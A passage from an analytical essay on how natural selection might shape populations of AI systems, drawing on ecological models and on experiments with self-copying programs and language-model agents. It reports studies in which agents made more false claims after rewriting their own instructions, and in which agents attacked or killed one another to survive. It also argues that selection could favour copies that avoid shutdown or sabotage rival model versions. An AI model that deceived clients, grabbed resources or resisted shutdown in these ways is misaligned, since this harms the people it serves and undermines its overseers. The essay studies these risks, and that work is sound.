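$R^*$ is also the amount of the resource that the winning lineage leaves unused, so a thriftier winner leaves less for everybody else. A population of A leaves 2.5 units, and one of B leaves 0.67. If people depended on the same electricity, they would be worse off with the thriftier systems, because those could keep multiplying after wasteful ones had stopped.

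The loss rate matters as much as scarcity. If $m$ rises above 0.44 in the example, A has the lower requirement and wins, even though B could survive alone until $m$ reached 0.5. *Effect of the dilution rate on microbial competition* (Winkler, Boets and colleagues, 2017) describes a real pair like this, two bacteria that live on nitrite in tanks where flowing liquid washes them out and so sets $m$. In a simulation that matched the experiment at one flow rate, the thrifty species won when the flow was slow. The fast grower won once the flow exceeded 0.64 tank volumes a day, although the thrifty one could have lived alone at up to 0.67. That range is narrow, but the result shows that shutting down AI systems at a high rate could favour the fastest copiers even when hardware was scarce.

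A growing supply has the same effect as a higher loss rate. If supply grows at rate $g$, a lineage has to grow at $g$ just to keep its share, so $m + g$ replaces $m$ in the formula. With losses at 0.2, A would win if $g$ exceeded 0.24, which is about 28% a year if the unit of time is a year. The parameters are invented, but the conclusion does not depend on their exact values. While people keep building data centers quickly, selection may keep favouring fast copying even if every chip is in use.

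Changes in supply can preserve both types, because A would gain when resources are plentiful and B when they are scarce. *On the Sympatric Evolution and Evolutionary Stability of Coexistence by Relative Nonlinearity* describes models in which such pairs coexist.

The analogy with ecology is weakest where resources are owned. Tilman's rule assumes that all competitors draw on one pool and do not interfere with one another, as *High predictability of direct competition between marine diatoms* notes. A company with a ten-year contract for a power station has its own supply, so its systems can survive there even if a rival's $R^*$ is lower. Private supplies also change which traits are favoured. *Dynamic Phenotypic Clustering in Noisy Ecosystems* models an environment divided into patches, where crowded patches favour speed and a slow but efficient species does well on a patch that it has mostly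 to itself. Similarly, an AI lineage that shares a power supply with rivals has a reason to use it before they do, while one that owns its supply can make it last.

### When size itself matters

So far, growth per head has depended on how much of the resource is left, and a lineage's own size has mattered only because it uses the resource up. Size can also have a direct effect, which a simple growth law captures:

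$$\frac{dx}{dt} = kx^p$$

Here $x$ is the size of the lineage, $k$ is its efficiency, and growth per head is $kx^{p-1}$. If $p = 1$, growth per head is constant, so the lineage grows exponentially. As the lineage gets larger, each member reproduces more slowly if $p$ is below 1 and faster if $p$ is above 1.

*Exponential growth for self-reproduction in a catalytic reaction network* (Kamimura and Kaneko, 2017) describes what happens when two lineages with the same $p$ compete for a fixed amount of space.

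If $p$ is below 1, they coexist. Whichever lineage is rare grows faster per head, so it recovers. The two settle where growth per head is equal, at sizes in the ratio

$$\frac{x_1}{x_2} = \left(\frac{k_1}{k_2}\right)^{1/(1-p)}$$

With $p = 1/2$, a lineage that is twice as efficient ends up four times as large, but does not eliminate the other.

If $p = 1$, the more efficient lineage takes over completely, however small its advantage and however late it started.

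If $p$ is above 1, an early lead can outweigh efficiency. With $p = 2$, growth per head is $kx$, so a lineage of 10 systems with $k = 1$ outcompetes a lineage of 4 systems with $k = 2$. Once one lineage dominates, a more efficient one that starts small cannot establish itself.

The simple equation predicts coexistence because growth per head becomes infinitely fast as $x$ approaches zero, so a lineage with $p$ below 1 can never die out. *The ecology and evolution of sub-exponential replicators* (Kovács, Barabás and colleagues, 2026) replaces the equation with a model of why growth slows. In this model, replicators are molecular strands that can stick to others of the same type, and a stuck strand cannot copy itself. Strands of a rare type seldom meet each other, so the type grows exponentially, at a fast but finite rate. It can join an established community only if that rate exceeds the rate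 at which the system removes strands.

This limits diversity. In a simulated community of ten types, Kovács and colleagues lowered the total number of strands that the system could hold, and types died out one by one until only the one that grew fastest when rare was left. They also made one type unable to stick to itself, so that it always grew exponentially. When they then increased the system's capacity, that type took up all of the increase. It could come to dominate even if it copied itself more slowly than the others, which could then die out by chance.

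When resources are scarce, the result can be the reverse. *On the exclusion of exponential autocatalysts by sub-exponential autocatalysts* (Sakref and Rivoire, 2023) shows that a type with a lower $p$ and a high enough $k$ can exclude an exponential one. In the paper's equations, an exponential type with $k = 1$ can survive alone on any supply above 1 unit, but it needs more than 5 units when it competes with a type that has $p = 1/2$ and $k = 2$. An AI lineage that slowed its own growth might therefore keep out one that did not, but only while hardware was scarce. If people kept adding data centers, the lineage that did not slow itself would get most of the new capacity.

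### Which growth law fits AI

If growth per system rises by 10% when a lineage doubles in size, $p$ is about 1.14, and if it falls by 10%, $p$ is about 0.85. The value of $p$ probably depends on what limits the lineage's growth.

Agents that rent servers and work independently would have $p = 1$ as long as there were enough customers and servers, because a thousand agents would earn a thousand times as much as one. Once they competed for the same customers, $p$ would fall below 1. That would protect smaller lineages only if agents competed mostly with others of their own lineage, because, as Kovács and colleagues stress, coexistence requires each type to inhibit itself more than it inhibits others. If every lineage sold the same service, a rare one would face the same low prices as a common one, so being rare would give it no advantage.

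Physical construction could also lower $p$. Kamimura and Kaneko simulated clusters so crowded that only members at the edge had room to reproduce. Growth was proportional to the size of the edge, which gives $p = 1/2$ on a flat surface and $p = 2/3$ in three dimensions. Machines would grow this way if they spread outward and filled the space behind them.

Research raises $p$, because a better design can be installed in every system of a lineage and a larger lineage can pay for more research. *The monetary growth order* (von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry, 2012) applies the growth law to capital and cites the economist Brian Arthur, who argued that returns diminish for firms based on natural resources and increase for firms based on knowledge. AI companies are both kinds of firm, since they need research as well as chips and electricity.

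With $p = 1.14$, a rival one tenth the size of the leader would need a $k$ about 37% higher to keep pace. A good new design could overcome this large handicap. The handicap would shrink if the rival could copy the leader's discoveries, because the leader's research would then raise $k$ for all competitors.

The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic suggests that AI assistance is raising $k$ over time, which could happen with any value of $p$. Estimating $p$ would require comparing developers of different sizes to see whether the larger ones gain more per system from their own research.

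One conjecture is that $p$ exceeds 1 while research is the bottleneck, stays near 1 while copies fill existing hardware, and falls below 1 when customers or building sites run short. If so, early leaders would gain most of their advantage in the research phase.

Governments could also change $p$. Von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry propose that central banks lower the exponent for interest on money, so that large fortunes grow by a smaller percentage than small ones. At 5% interest and $p = 1$, any sum grows 148-fold in a century. At $p = 0.95$, one euro grows 87-fold and a billion euros only 5.5-fold. A tax on computing power that rose with the owner's holdings would work in much the same way and make it easier for a better but smaller lineage to catch up.

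### Selection for spreading

Where there is empty territory, a lineage can also gain by getting there first. The best-documented case is the cane toad, which people released in north-eastern Australia in 1935 to control insect pests. The toads' advance across the tropics sped up from about 15 to 60 kilometres a year (Hudson, McCurry and colleagues, 2016, *Constructing an Invasion Machine*). *Increased rates of dispersal of free-ranging cane toads* (Shine, Alford and colleagues, 2021) combined 44 radio-tracking studies of 650 toads and found that the distance a toad travelled per day rose from about 20 metres to 200 as they crossed tropical Australia. Offspring raised in captivity inherit their parents' tendency to travel shorter or longer distances.

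Shine and colleagues give two reasons. First, toads at the front have few competitors, so selection there favours fast reproduction. Second, only the toads that travel farthest reach the front in each generation, so they breed with one another, and some of their offspring travel farther still. This second process, called spatial sorting, can spread a trait that does not increase the number of offspring and may even be harmful. Hudson and colleagues note that toads at the front often have arthritis of the spine.

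An experiment with bean beetles supports this explanation. In *Rapid evolution of dispersal ability makes biological invasions faster and more variable*, Ochocki and Miller (2017) let some populations spread normally and disrupted the sorting in others. After ten generations, the populations with sorting had spread 8.9% farther, and the distances varied far more among them.

Faster spreading does not always evolve. It did not in Hawai'i's toads, probably because suitable habitat there is patchy and long journeys are risky. In eastern Australia, toads closer to the front did not travel farther, and cold nights seem to hold them back. Good spreaders are not always fast breeders either. *Historical contingency limits adaptive diversification in a spatially structured environment* reports experiments in which populations at the edge grew more slowly and reached higher densities than those at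 the centre, the opposite of what the r/K scheme predicts.

Sorting would matter little for AI systems on today's internet, which has no slowly advancing edge because a copy can reach a server on another continent in less than a second. It would matter more for machines that have to travel and build. If some of them left for new sites sooner than others, and their successors inherited the tendency, the earliest leavers would accumulate at the frontier. Within the solar system, asteroids are separated by long empty stretches, so they may resemble Hawai'i more than northern Australia. Expansion between stars would give sorting much more time and territory.

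### Theft and defence

A lineage can also get resources by taking what others have produced. *How public can public goods be?* models microbes that make a resource which their neighbours can use without making it themselves. The producers win if the share they keep adds more to their fitness than production takes away, and otherwise the non-producers win.

Suppose an AI lineage spends 30 units of energy to build a power station that yields 100. If it keeps 40 and everyone can use the other 60, it comes out 10 units ahead of a lineage that builds nothing. If it can keep only 20, it falls 10 units behind, although the station still yields far more energy than it took to build. Selection would then favour waiting for others to build. Locks, property law and encryption raise the share a builder keeps, so they help determine whether selection favours producing resources or taking them.

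Defence also involves a trade-off, and Tilman's formula shows when selection favours it. Suppose thieves raise lineage B's loss rate from 0.2 to 0.3, which raises its $R^*$ from 0.67 to 1.5. A version of B that uses some of its resources for security keeps its loss rate at 0.2, but its maximum reproduction rate falls from 0.5 to 0.4, so its $R^*$ is 1.0. The defended version wins while there are thieves. If they disappear, the undefended version has the lower $R^*$ again and takes over, which leaves the population vulnerable to new thieves.

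How much food-gathering ability a type gives up for defence can determine whether two types coexist. *Defense–competition trade‐offs shape prey eco‐evolutionary dynamics across environmental gradients* models prey that divide their effort between gathering food and avoiding predators. Two types could coexist only if the trade-off was weak; otherwise, the type that gathered the most food always won.

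Thieves and defenders may also drive each other to improve. Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024), in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, describe how arms races between learning systems have produced increasingly complex skills. They doubt this can continue indefinitely in zero-sum contests, because the players tend to end up with a few strategies that beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

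### Specialists

Competition can also lead lineages to use different resources. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues note that when a growing population puts pressure on its resources, selection favours individuals that find resources others have overlooked. An AI lineage might do better by running on old chips that nobody else wants than by bidding against others for new ones.

In a uniform and steady environment, Tilman's theory allows as many lineages to coexist as there are limiting resources. *Mechanistic prediction of community composition across resource conditions and species richness* gives two conditions for coexistence: different resources must limit different species, and each species must consume more of the resource that limits it most. Suppose one AI lineage runs on old, inefficient chips, which are easy to get but use a lot of electricity. Another runs on the newest chips, which use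 little electricity but are hard to get. As the old-chip lineage grows, it makes electricity scarce, which hurts it more than its rival. As the new-chip lineage grows, it makes new chips scarce and mostly hurts itself, so neither lineage can grow enough to eliminate the other.

This works only if being better at using one resource means being worse at using another. Bernhardt and colleagues found no such trade-off in their algae. Populations that evolved to need less of one resource often needed less of another too, and a lineage that improved at everything could exclude the specialists. Yet evolution also created differences that would allow coexistence. Theory predicted stable coexistence for 1 of the 10 possible pairs of populations from before the experiment, and for 28% of 698 pairs from after it.

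When the resource supply varies, either specialists or generalists can win. *Population dynamics of generalist and specialist strategies under feast-famine cycles* models microbes that die faster in a famine if they grew fast during the feast before it. Which strategy won in the model depended on how much fast growth raised the death rate and how fast the microbes grew on average.

AI systems may form fewer lasting niches than organisms do, because software is easier to repurpose than a body part such as a finch's beak. A data center can load a different model within minutes, and one general model can do many kinds of work. Lasting specialisation is most likely to come from differences that are expensive to change, such as the type of chip, the site and the power supply.

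### Conditions and favoured traits

| Condition | What selection favours |
|---|---|
| Plenty of unused hardware and energy | Fast copying, even if wasteful |
| One shared, steady and scarce resource | The lowest $R^*$: surviving on what rivals cannot live on |
| Scarcity with heavy losses or fast-growing supply | Fast copying, sometimes despite a higher $K$ |
| Supply that swings between glut and shortage | Possibly both fast and thrifty lineages |
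| Growth per system that rises with lineage size ($p > 1$) | An early lead, even over a more efficient rival |
| Growth per system that falls as a lineage crowds itself ($p < 1$) | Several lineages, though not an unlimited number |
| Continuous empty territory that takes time to cross | Travelling far and setting off early |
| Rivals able to take what others build | Theft if builders keep too little; defence if its cost is less than the losses it prevents |
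| Several limiting resources and real trade-offs between them | Specialisation |

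## What evolved in experiments with programs and language-model agents

Theory predicts that selection will favour taking more resources under some conditions, needing fewer under others, and stealing if builders keep too little of what they build. Researchers have observed all three evolve in populations of small computer programs. The evidence from language-model agents is newer and more limited. In some of the studies with the most alarming results, the agents did not pass on any differences to successors, so selection cannot explain their behaviour.

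### Tierra

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer whose memory fills with programs that copy themselves. Processor time stands in for energy, and memory for space. Ray put a single 80-instruction program into a memory with room for 60,000 instructions. After about 400,000 steps, some 375 copies had nearly filled it, and the system began deleting programs, mostly the oldest and those that had made the most errors. Random changes to the code supplied variation, and nobody scored the programs.

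Programs could run each other's code but not overwrite it, and parasites appeared within a few million steps. The original program measured its length by searching for a marker at its end. Changing a single bit could turn the marker in front of its copying code into an end marker. The program then measured itself as only 45 instructions long and produced offspring without the copying code. These offspring could still reproduce by running the copying code of an intact program nearby.

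Parasites did not damage their hosts directly, but they multiplied faster because they had less code to copy. When hosts became scarce, most parasites had no copying code within reach and died, which let the hosts recover. Some hosts evolved resistance, and at least one parasite evolved a way around it. Later, some programs evolved to take over the processor of a parasite that ran their copying code and use it to copy themselves. These programs drove the parasites to extinction.

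Program length depended on how the system shared out processor time. Ray gave a program of length $L$ a turn of

$$\text{steps per turn} \propto L^{s}$$

If $s = 0$, every program gets the same number of steps, and short programs have the advantage because they finish copying sooner. If $s = 1$, length itself gives no advantage. When $s$ was above 1, programs usually grew to several hundred instructions, and in one run to more than 23,000. A data center that gave every AI system the same allowance of computing time would favour small systems, as in the $s = 0$ case.

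Tierra is an early example of the parasitism that Müller and colleagues expect in ecosystem settings. But its parasites could exist only because Ray let programs run each other's code. Ray also kept the experiment inside a simulated computer because he was concerned that programs evolving on real machines could become viruses that would be hard to eradicate.

### Avida

In Avida, another system of self-copying programs, a program's inherited code can affect how much processor time it gets, so experiments can test whether selection favours acquiring more of it.

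In the trials where programs could receive more than an equal share, Ofria and colleagues gave extra processor time to those that performed certain logical operations. They rewarded no operations in one environment, 10 in another and 78 in a third, and ran 100 trials in each, with up to 3,600 programs per trial. The more operations they rewarded, the longer the programs became. Longer programs took more time to copy, but their extra processor time more than offset the delay.

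This is direct evidence for selection on resource acquisition, at least in small programs. It has two limits. The researchers adjusted the shares of processor time so that programs were not penalized for length alone, and without that adjustment some abilities might not have been worth the extra code. They also chose which operations to reward, so programs could gain processor time only by performing those operations.

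In those trials, the reward for an operation did not run out. In *Adaptive Radiation from Resource Competition in Digital Organisms* (2004), Chow, Wilke and colleagues supplied nine resources that could run out. Each was available only to programs that performed a particular operation, and the more programs used a resource, the less each one got. They evolved populations of 3,000 programs at supply rates that differed by up to a factor of a million, with 25 runs at each rate.

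| Supply | What evolved |
|---|---|
| Very low | Programs that used none of the nine resources and lived on the basic allowance all programs received |
| Intermediate | Several coexisting types, at most six, with different diets |
| Very high | One fast-copying type that used the easiest resources |

The last two rows agree with ecological theory, in which several limiting resources favour specialists and abundant resources favour speed. The first row is more surprising, because scarcity did not make these programs acquisitive. Performing an operation took more processor time than the small reward was worth. Scarcity favours the ability to get resources only if enough remain to make getting them worthwhile.

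Some newer systems do not need a hand-written ancestor. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026), self-replication and the ability to solve mathematical problems evolved together from random 32-byte programs. *Tapes Together Strong* (Jha, Cicala and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system in which programs could steal energy from each other but mostly evolved not to.

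### Foragers that eat more in company

In Tierra and Avida, the programs' environment consisted only of processor time, memory and a few abstract resources. *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier, 2023) describes a simulation of thousands of foragers on a grid of 200 by 400 cells. Food spread from cells that already contained some, so a forager that ate everything around it destroyed its own future supply.

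A small neural network controlled each forager. Foragers that kept their energy high enough for long enough had offspring, which inherited the network with random changes. Any forager that ran out of energy died. The researchers never reset the grid during a million time steps.

At first food was plentiful and most foragers moved a lot. Once food ran low, a second type that stayed beside a patch of food and let it spread became common. From then on the two types coexisted. Staying put can be an advantage in this world because offspring start life next to their parent and inherit the patch.

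The researchers then tested 50 evolved foragers, each one alone. They measured a forager's greed as the share of short time windows with food in view in which it ate. Nine of the 50 were less greedy when food was abundant than when it was scarce. The researchers also ran a test with abundant food in which foragers could reproduce. As new foragers appeared, average consumption rose significantly, but then the group slowed down again, spread out and stayed near food without eating it.

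Selection produced the networks, but the burst of greed occurred because individual foragers responded to the presence of others. It began and ended so quickly that a change in inherited traits probably didn't cause it. The result somewhat supports the idea that competitors make each other greedier, though the effect here was temporary. It also shows that selection can favour restraint if a lineage keeps the benefit.

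The evidence is fragile because population and food both collapsed in three of the five runs, and Hamon and colleagues base their main analysis on one of the other two. A population that eats all the food around it may not survive long enough for restraint to evolve.

### A market that selects among prompts

The clearest evidence of selection among language-model agents comes from the simulated market described earlier, in which charging agents for each token shortened their answers. Pilgrim and colleagues compared this condition with two others. In one, tokens were free but each wrong answer drew a fine of 500 units. The other was a neutral control with no money.

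All agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. In each round, they all received the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). Every agent in the two markets started with 1,000 units and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. The researchers ran each condition ten times, with 20 agents and 25 rounds per run.

| | Errors fined | Tokens charged | Neutral control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was removed | Bankrupt agents | Bankrupt agents | Two agents at random each round |
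| Whose prompt was copied | One of the five most profitable | One of the five most profitable | Any agent's |
| Accuracy, first to last round | 37% to 94% | 37% to 10% | 38% to 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first to last round | 312 to 443 | 309 to 160 | 310 to 383 |
| Founders with descendants at the end, out of 20 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |

The payment rules explain why selection was so strong. Where errors cost money, an agent that is right a fraction $a$ of the time earns on average

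$$100 - 500(1 - a)$$

units a round, so it breaks even at 80% accuracy. At the initial 37%, it loses 215 units a round and goes bankrupt in about five rounds. Where tokens cost money, an agent that writes 309 of them loses 209 units a round and lasts about as long. It breaks even at 100 tokens. The average was still 160 in the last round, so the typical agent was still losing money and answers would probably have become shorter still if the market had continued.

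The family trees also show the effects of selection. In eight of the ten runs with a token charge, every agent in the last round descended from the same founder. This never happened in the neutral control, although slightly more agents were replaced there.

### What the control rules out

Selection may not explain all of the rise in accuracy from 37% to 94% in the market that fined errors. Accuracy in the control also rose, by 29 percentage points, about half as much. With only ten runs, the control's rise was not statistically significant, so it may be chance, but it is too large to ignore. It may also have come from the language model that reworded the prompts. If that model tends to add instructions about care and method, agents will become more accurate even without selection.

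Final accuracy was still significantly higher in the market that fined errors than in the control. If anything, this comparison understates the effect of selection, because the market replaced only 0.74 agents a round on average, compared with two in the control, so its prompts had been reworded fewer times. Answers in this market were not significantly longer than in the control (443 tokens compared with 383), so the comparison does not show that selection lengthened them. In the market that charged for tokens, both accuracy and length ended significantly below the control. There, selection had to outweigh any tendency of the rewording to make agents more thorough.

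The agents also could not have been deliberately exploiting the market. They had no memory, did not know about the payments, and never learned whether their answers were right. The model that reworded the prompts knew none of the rules either. Claude may well have learned in training that tokens usually cost money, but the same model ran in all three conditions, so this knowledge cannot explain why the conditions diverged.

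### Correlated traits

Accuracy collapsed in the second market, although the market did not reward wrong answers. It fell because language models solve long multiplications better if they write out the steps, and the charge selected against writing them out. Biologists call such characteristics correlated traits, because selection on one also changes the other. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and tokens used was 0.82. It was about as strong within each condition, including the control, so it was a property of the model rather than a result of selection.

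In the simplest model of correlated traits, if selection acts only on the number of tokens $t$, average accuracy $a$ changes by

$$\Delta \bar{a} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(a,t)}{\mathrm{Var}(t)}\,\Delta \bar{t}$$

The fraction is the slope of the best-fit line for predicting accuracy from token count, counting only inherited differences between agents. If the slope is zero, even strong selection for short answers does not change accuracy.

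A tendency to acquire resources can spread without being useful itself if it is correlated with a trait that is selected for. Suppose agents that are good at finishing long tasks also tend to request more computing time. Customers who pay for finished tasks would then select for agents that request computing time, even if the requests didn't help the customers. The correlation could also be negative, and nobody seems to have measured it.

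Pilgrim and colleagues compare the cheap, useless agents to the selfish systems that Hendrycks describes. The comparison holds only where customers don't check answers, as in this market, where any answer earned 100 units. A customer who checked would have stopped paying an agent that was right 10% of the time.

The experiment was also limited to one model and one type of task, and Pilgrim and colleagues adjusted the rewording instruction, population size and number of rounds in a pilot. The agents did not trade or communicate. Money had less effect than it would in a real market. It kept an agent alive and could place it among the five possible parents, but the agent could not spend it on copies, and the richest of the five had no more offspring on average than the poorest. The researchers gave every new agent its starting balance.

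### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

Each agent in the bidding contests of *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) changed itself, whereas individual agents in the simulated market stayed the same. Two agents competed for a contract in each of 50 scenarios, and each had a private profile stating its real abilities, costs and delivery times. GPT-4o played a client, who chose a winner based on what the bidders said. It also played an auditor, who could read the profiles and counted false claims.

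Agents running on six different models each read the transcript of a contest, considered why they had won or lost, and rewrote their own instructions. When the instructions did not mention deception, win rates rose from 2–10% to 20–48% after the revision. The share of turns containing deception rose in all six models, from 36–64% to 48–78%.

Before any revision, though, the models already made at least one false claim in 84–94% of contests, so competition did not introduce the lying. Revision mostly made false claims more frequent. It is unclear how much the extra deception helped, because the new instructions could have improved the bids in other ways.

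Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", which in biology means a strategy that rare alternatives cannot invade once nearly everyone uses it. Their experiment cannot show that, because it contains no population in which strategies spread, and each agent revised its instructions only once. It shows individual adaptation by agents that could see what had worked, whereas agents in the simulated market never had a reason to choose anything. The choice is explicit in the agents' reflections, where Gemini chose deception 80% of the time when it was free to revise its instructions as it liked.

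The researchers also told some agents to revise towards honesty. Gemini then won every contract, with deception in only about 40% of its turns. But the false claims were concentrated in fewer turns, and by the auditor's count Gemini made more than five per contest, compared with about 3.7 for agents that revised freely. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how a truly honest bidder would do.

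Agents in the contests had no lasting reputations, and the client could not check anything. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) simulated online shops where sellers did have reputations. Adding warranties there brought deception close to zero under two kinds of economic pressure, but not during a price war. Such rules could reduce what an agent gains by lying.

Revision could still contribute to selection. If owners copied the agents that won the most contracts, along with their revised instructions, the copies would inherit a strategy that their parent had worked out. Deceptive variants would then be available for selection from the start and would not have to arise through a chance rewording.

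### Attacks under pressure

Evidence of aggression comes from simulated worlds where agents can starve. Pasichnyk (2026), in *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, put 16 agents on a grid with food sources. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model. Each agent used up some food every turn and died if it ran out. It could gather, move, trade, rest, train or attack a neighbour. Their instructions included no advice about how to behave.

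Across five levels of food cost, attacks made up the largest share of actions at the middle level (14.6%) and the smallest at the harshest (9.5%), where 15 of the 16 agents died within 20 turns. Trade also peaked at the middle level, with 29 exchanges compared with 8 to 16 at the others.

In another game, Pasichnyk set the food cost at its lowest level and let agents reproduce in pairs, with one agent proposing and the other accepting or refusing. The idea was that all could survive but not all would reproduce. The agents made no attacks in 40 turns, whereas two ordinary games with the same food cost had 76 and 85 attacks in 60 turns. Pasichnyk suggests that attacking a potential mate made no sense to the agents.

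Other explanations are at least as plausible. The reproduction game also had a smaller grid and let agents send messages, so they could do more than fight. This setup was played only once, as were most of the others. Seven of the 19 agents, including the three born during the game, had still died by the end.

Selection had almost no opportunity to act in any of these games. Offspring did inherit characteristics such as strength and speed, but there were only three offspring. The decision to attack came from the same model throughout, and no strategy passed from one game to the next.

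In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. Either agent could kill the other and take its energy. Whether they attacked depended on the model and the wording of the prompt. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, but in only 16.7% when the prompt called the situation a game. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half the trials with either wording, and neither of the two Claude models attacked. These percentages are all multiples of one sixth, so there may have been only six trials per model and wording.

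In a larger version of the same world, agents gathered around two energy-rich patches. They could see nearby food and walk to it, so this is a small example of AI agents reaching resources by planning. Once they had plenty of energy, the GPT-4.1-mini agents mostly stayed where they were, while the GPT-4o agents kept exploring.

If different models had shared one world and attackers had left more offspring, aggression could have spread by selection. Neither study tested this. An attacker gains energy but may also provoke retaliation, so it is unclear whether attackers would leave more offspring.

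### What became common, and why

| Study | What offspring inherited | What became common | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray | Program code | Thrift, parasitism and theft of processor time | Selection between lineages |
| Ofria and colleagues | Program code | Thrift with equal shares; acquisition when programs could earn more | Selection between lineages |
| Chow and colleagues | Program code | Specialised acquisition at intermediate supply | Selection between lineages |
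| Hamon and colleagues | Neural network | Roaming and restraint, with brief greed in company | Selection for the networks; individual response for the greed |
| Pilgrim and colleagues | Prompt | Accuracy where errors cost money; thrift and wrong answers where tokens did | Selection between lineages, with some possible bias from rewording |
| Ying and colleagues | Nothing, as there were no offspring | Denser deceit | Individual adaptation |
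| Pasichnyk | Strength, speed and similar traits, in one game | Aggression in the survival games | Response to model and situation |
| Masumori and Ikegami | No differences in model or prompt | Aggression in some models | Response to model and prompt |

The experiments with small programs support the link between inherited abilities and a larger share of resources. For language-model agents, there is good evidence that selection can produce thrift and can favor whatever a market pays for. There is no evidence yet that selection produces deceit or aggression, although agents show both even without selection.

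### What nobody has tested

No experiment has tested the whole argument, which would require agents that build modified successors using resources they earn. In the simulated market, a separate program removed agents and created their replacements. Hintze's tiny models produced their own successors but could not increase their budgets. *TerraLingua* (2026) comes fairly close, with language-model agents that gather energy, reproduce and die. However, it studied culture, and it reports shared norms and division of labour but not whether the more acquisitive agents left more descendants.

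These experiments also lack physical resources. Energy is a number that the researchers' software adds to an agent's account. No agent had to wait three years for a factory, compete with phone manufacturers for memory chips or get permission to connect to a power grid. Such delays could weaken selection for acquisition by postponing its benefits, or strengthen it by giving a lasting advantage to the agents that secured supplies first.

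The experiments with language-model agents were also short. In the market that fined errors, about 19 new agents joined each population of 20 over a whole run, which is less than one full turnover. The market that charged for tokens had about two and a half turnovers. Results over such short periods may not predict what happens later. In Tierra, when length itself gave no advantage, programs stayed close to their original 80 instructions for between 178 million and 1.44 billion steps. Then, within one or two million steps, programs of 400 to 800 instructions took over.

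## Cooperation among copies and the unit that competes

In most of these experiments, each program or agent competed for itself. But a popular language model runs as many copies at once, and the unit that competes could be all the copies together, the firm that runs them, or a group of people and AI systems. Selection favours different traits depending on which of these competes. For example, if an agent gives up its chip to another copy that can use it better, the agent leaves no descendants, but the model may end up with more copies than before.

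| What competes | What selection favours |
|---|---|
| A single running copy | Holding on to hardware and avoiding shutdown |
| All copies of one model | Passing hardware to whichever copy uses it best, and shutting down when that helps the rest |
| A firm with its models | Earning money for the firm, which may then replace the model |
| A group of people and AI systems | People and systems that do well together, even if they come to depend on each other |

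Selection can act on several of these at once, and in opposite directions.

### Hamilton's rule for exact copies

The biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when selection favours helping others at a cost to oneself. A tendency to help spreads if

$$rb > c$$

where $c$ is the number of offspring the helper loses, $b$ is the number the recipient gains, and $r$ is their genetic relatedness. Human siblings have an $r$ of 1/2, so helping a sibling has to bring more than twice what it costs. Two exact copies of an AI system can have an $r$ of 1, so any help that brings more than it costs can spread, even if the helper shuts down for good.

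Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, note that Hamilton's rule assumes weak selection and additive effects on fitness. They tested the rule on simulated robots that foraged for tokens. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* describes the experiment. One robot could push a small token to the nest, but a large token needed several robots. Unrelated robots evolved to push small tokens, while related robots evolved to push large ones together, even though this reduced their own fitness.

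Language models may also cooperate with their copies without being selected to, because they predict that the copies will decide as they do. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play the prisoner's dilemma, a game where each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The researchers gave each model a score for its similarity to the other player. Six models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of trials at 80% similarity but less often at higher scores. Some models responded even to scores that were random noise, so a rival might be able to exploit them just by claiming to be similar.

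### When the rivals are copies too

Relatedness depends on who the competitors are. Pizzari and Foster (2008), in *Sperm Sociality*, give the formula

$$r = \frac{p_R - p}{p_A - p}$$

where $p_A$, $p_R$ and $p$ are the frequencies of the gene for the behaviour in the individual that acts, in the recipient, and among all the competitors. For AI systems, the "gene" is whatever inherited difference causes the behaviour.

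Suppose a firm has fine-tuned two nearly identical versions of a model and will keep only one. One version tends to sabotage its rival and the other does not. Then $p_A = 1$, $p_R = 0$ and $p = 1/2$, so $r = -1$, and sabotage can spread even though almost all the weights are the same. Pizzari and Foster calculate the same value for two sister honeybee queens, which fight to the death because a colony needs only one.

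If all the competitors are copies of the same model, the formula gives 0/0 because there is no other type to gain share from, so helping achieves nothing. For example, a data center has 100 units of compute, each running one copy of either model A or model B. One copy of A shuts down so that another copy of A can use its unit to finish a job, which pays for three new copies. There are then 102 copies for 100 units, and each is equally likely to get one. If all of them are copies of A, A holds 100 units, as it did before.

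| Copies of A before | Copies of A afterwards, on average | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.8 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 51.0 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 90.2 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 |

If A holds a share $a$ of the units, its gain is about $(1-a)(b-c)$. If A holds all the units, it gains nothing, because the two additional copies only displace two other copies of A.

If hardware elsewhere were empty, the gain would be a full two copies in every case. *Population viscosity promotes altruism under density-dependent dispersal* lists similar exceptions in biology, including groups that can grow, empty sites to expand into, and relatives that move together. Selection for helping should therefore be strongest while a lineage is surrounded by rivals or still has room to expand, and weakest once it has filled its surroundings.

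### Lineages that sacrifice their members

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that copies willing to die for their lineage would outcompete copies that care about themselves. The paper is about emulations, which are software models that behave like particular human brains. In the paper, a superorganism is a group of related emulations that will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Shulman's talk *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010) extends the argument to intelligent programs in general.

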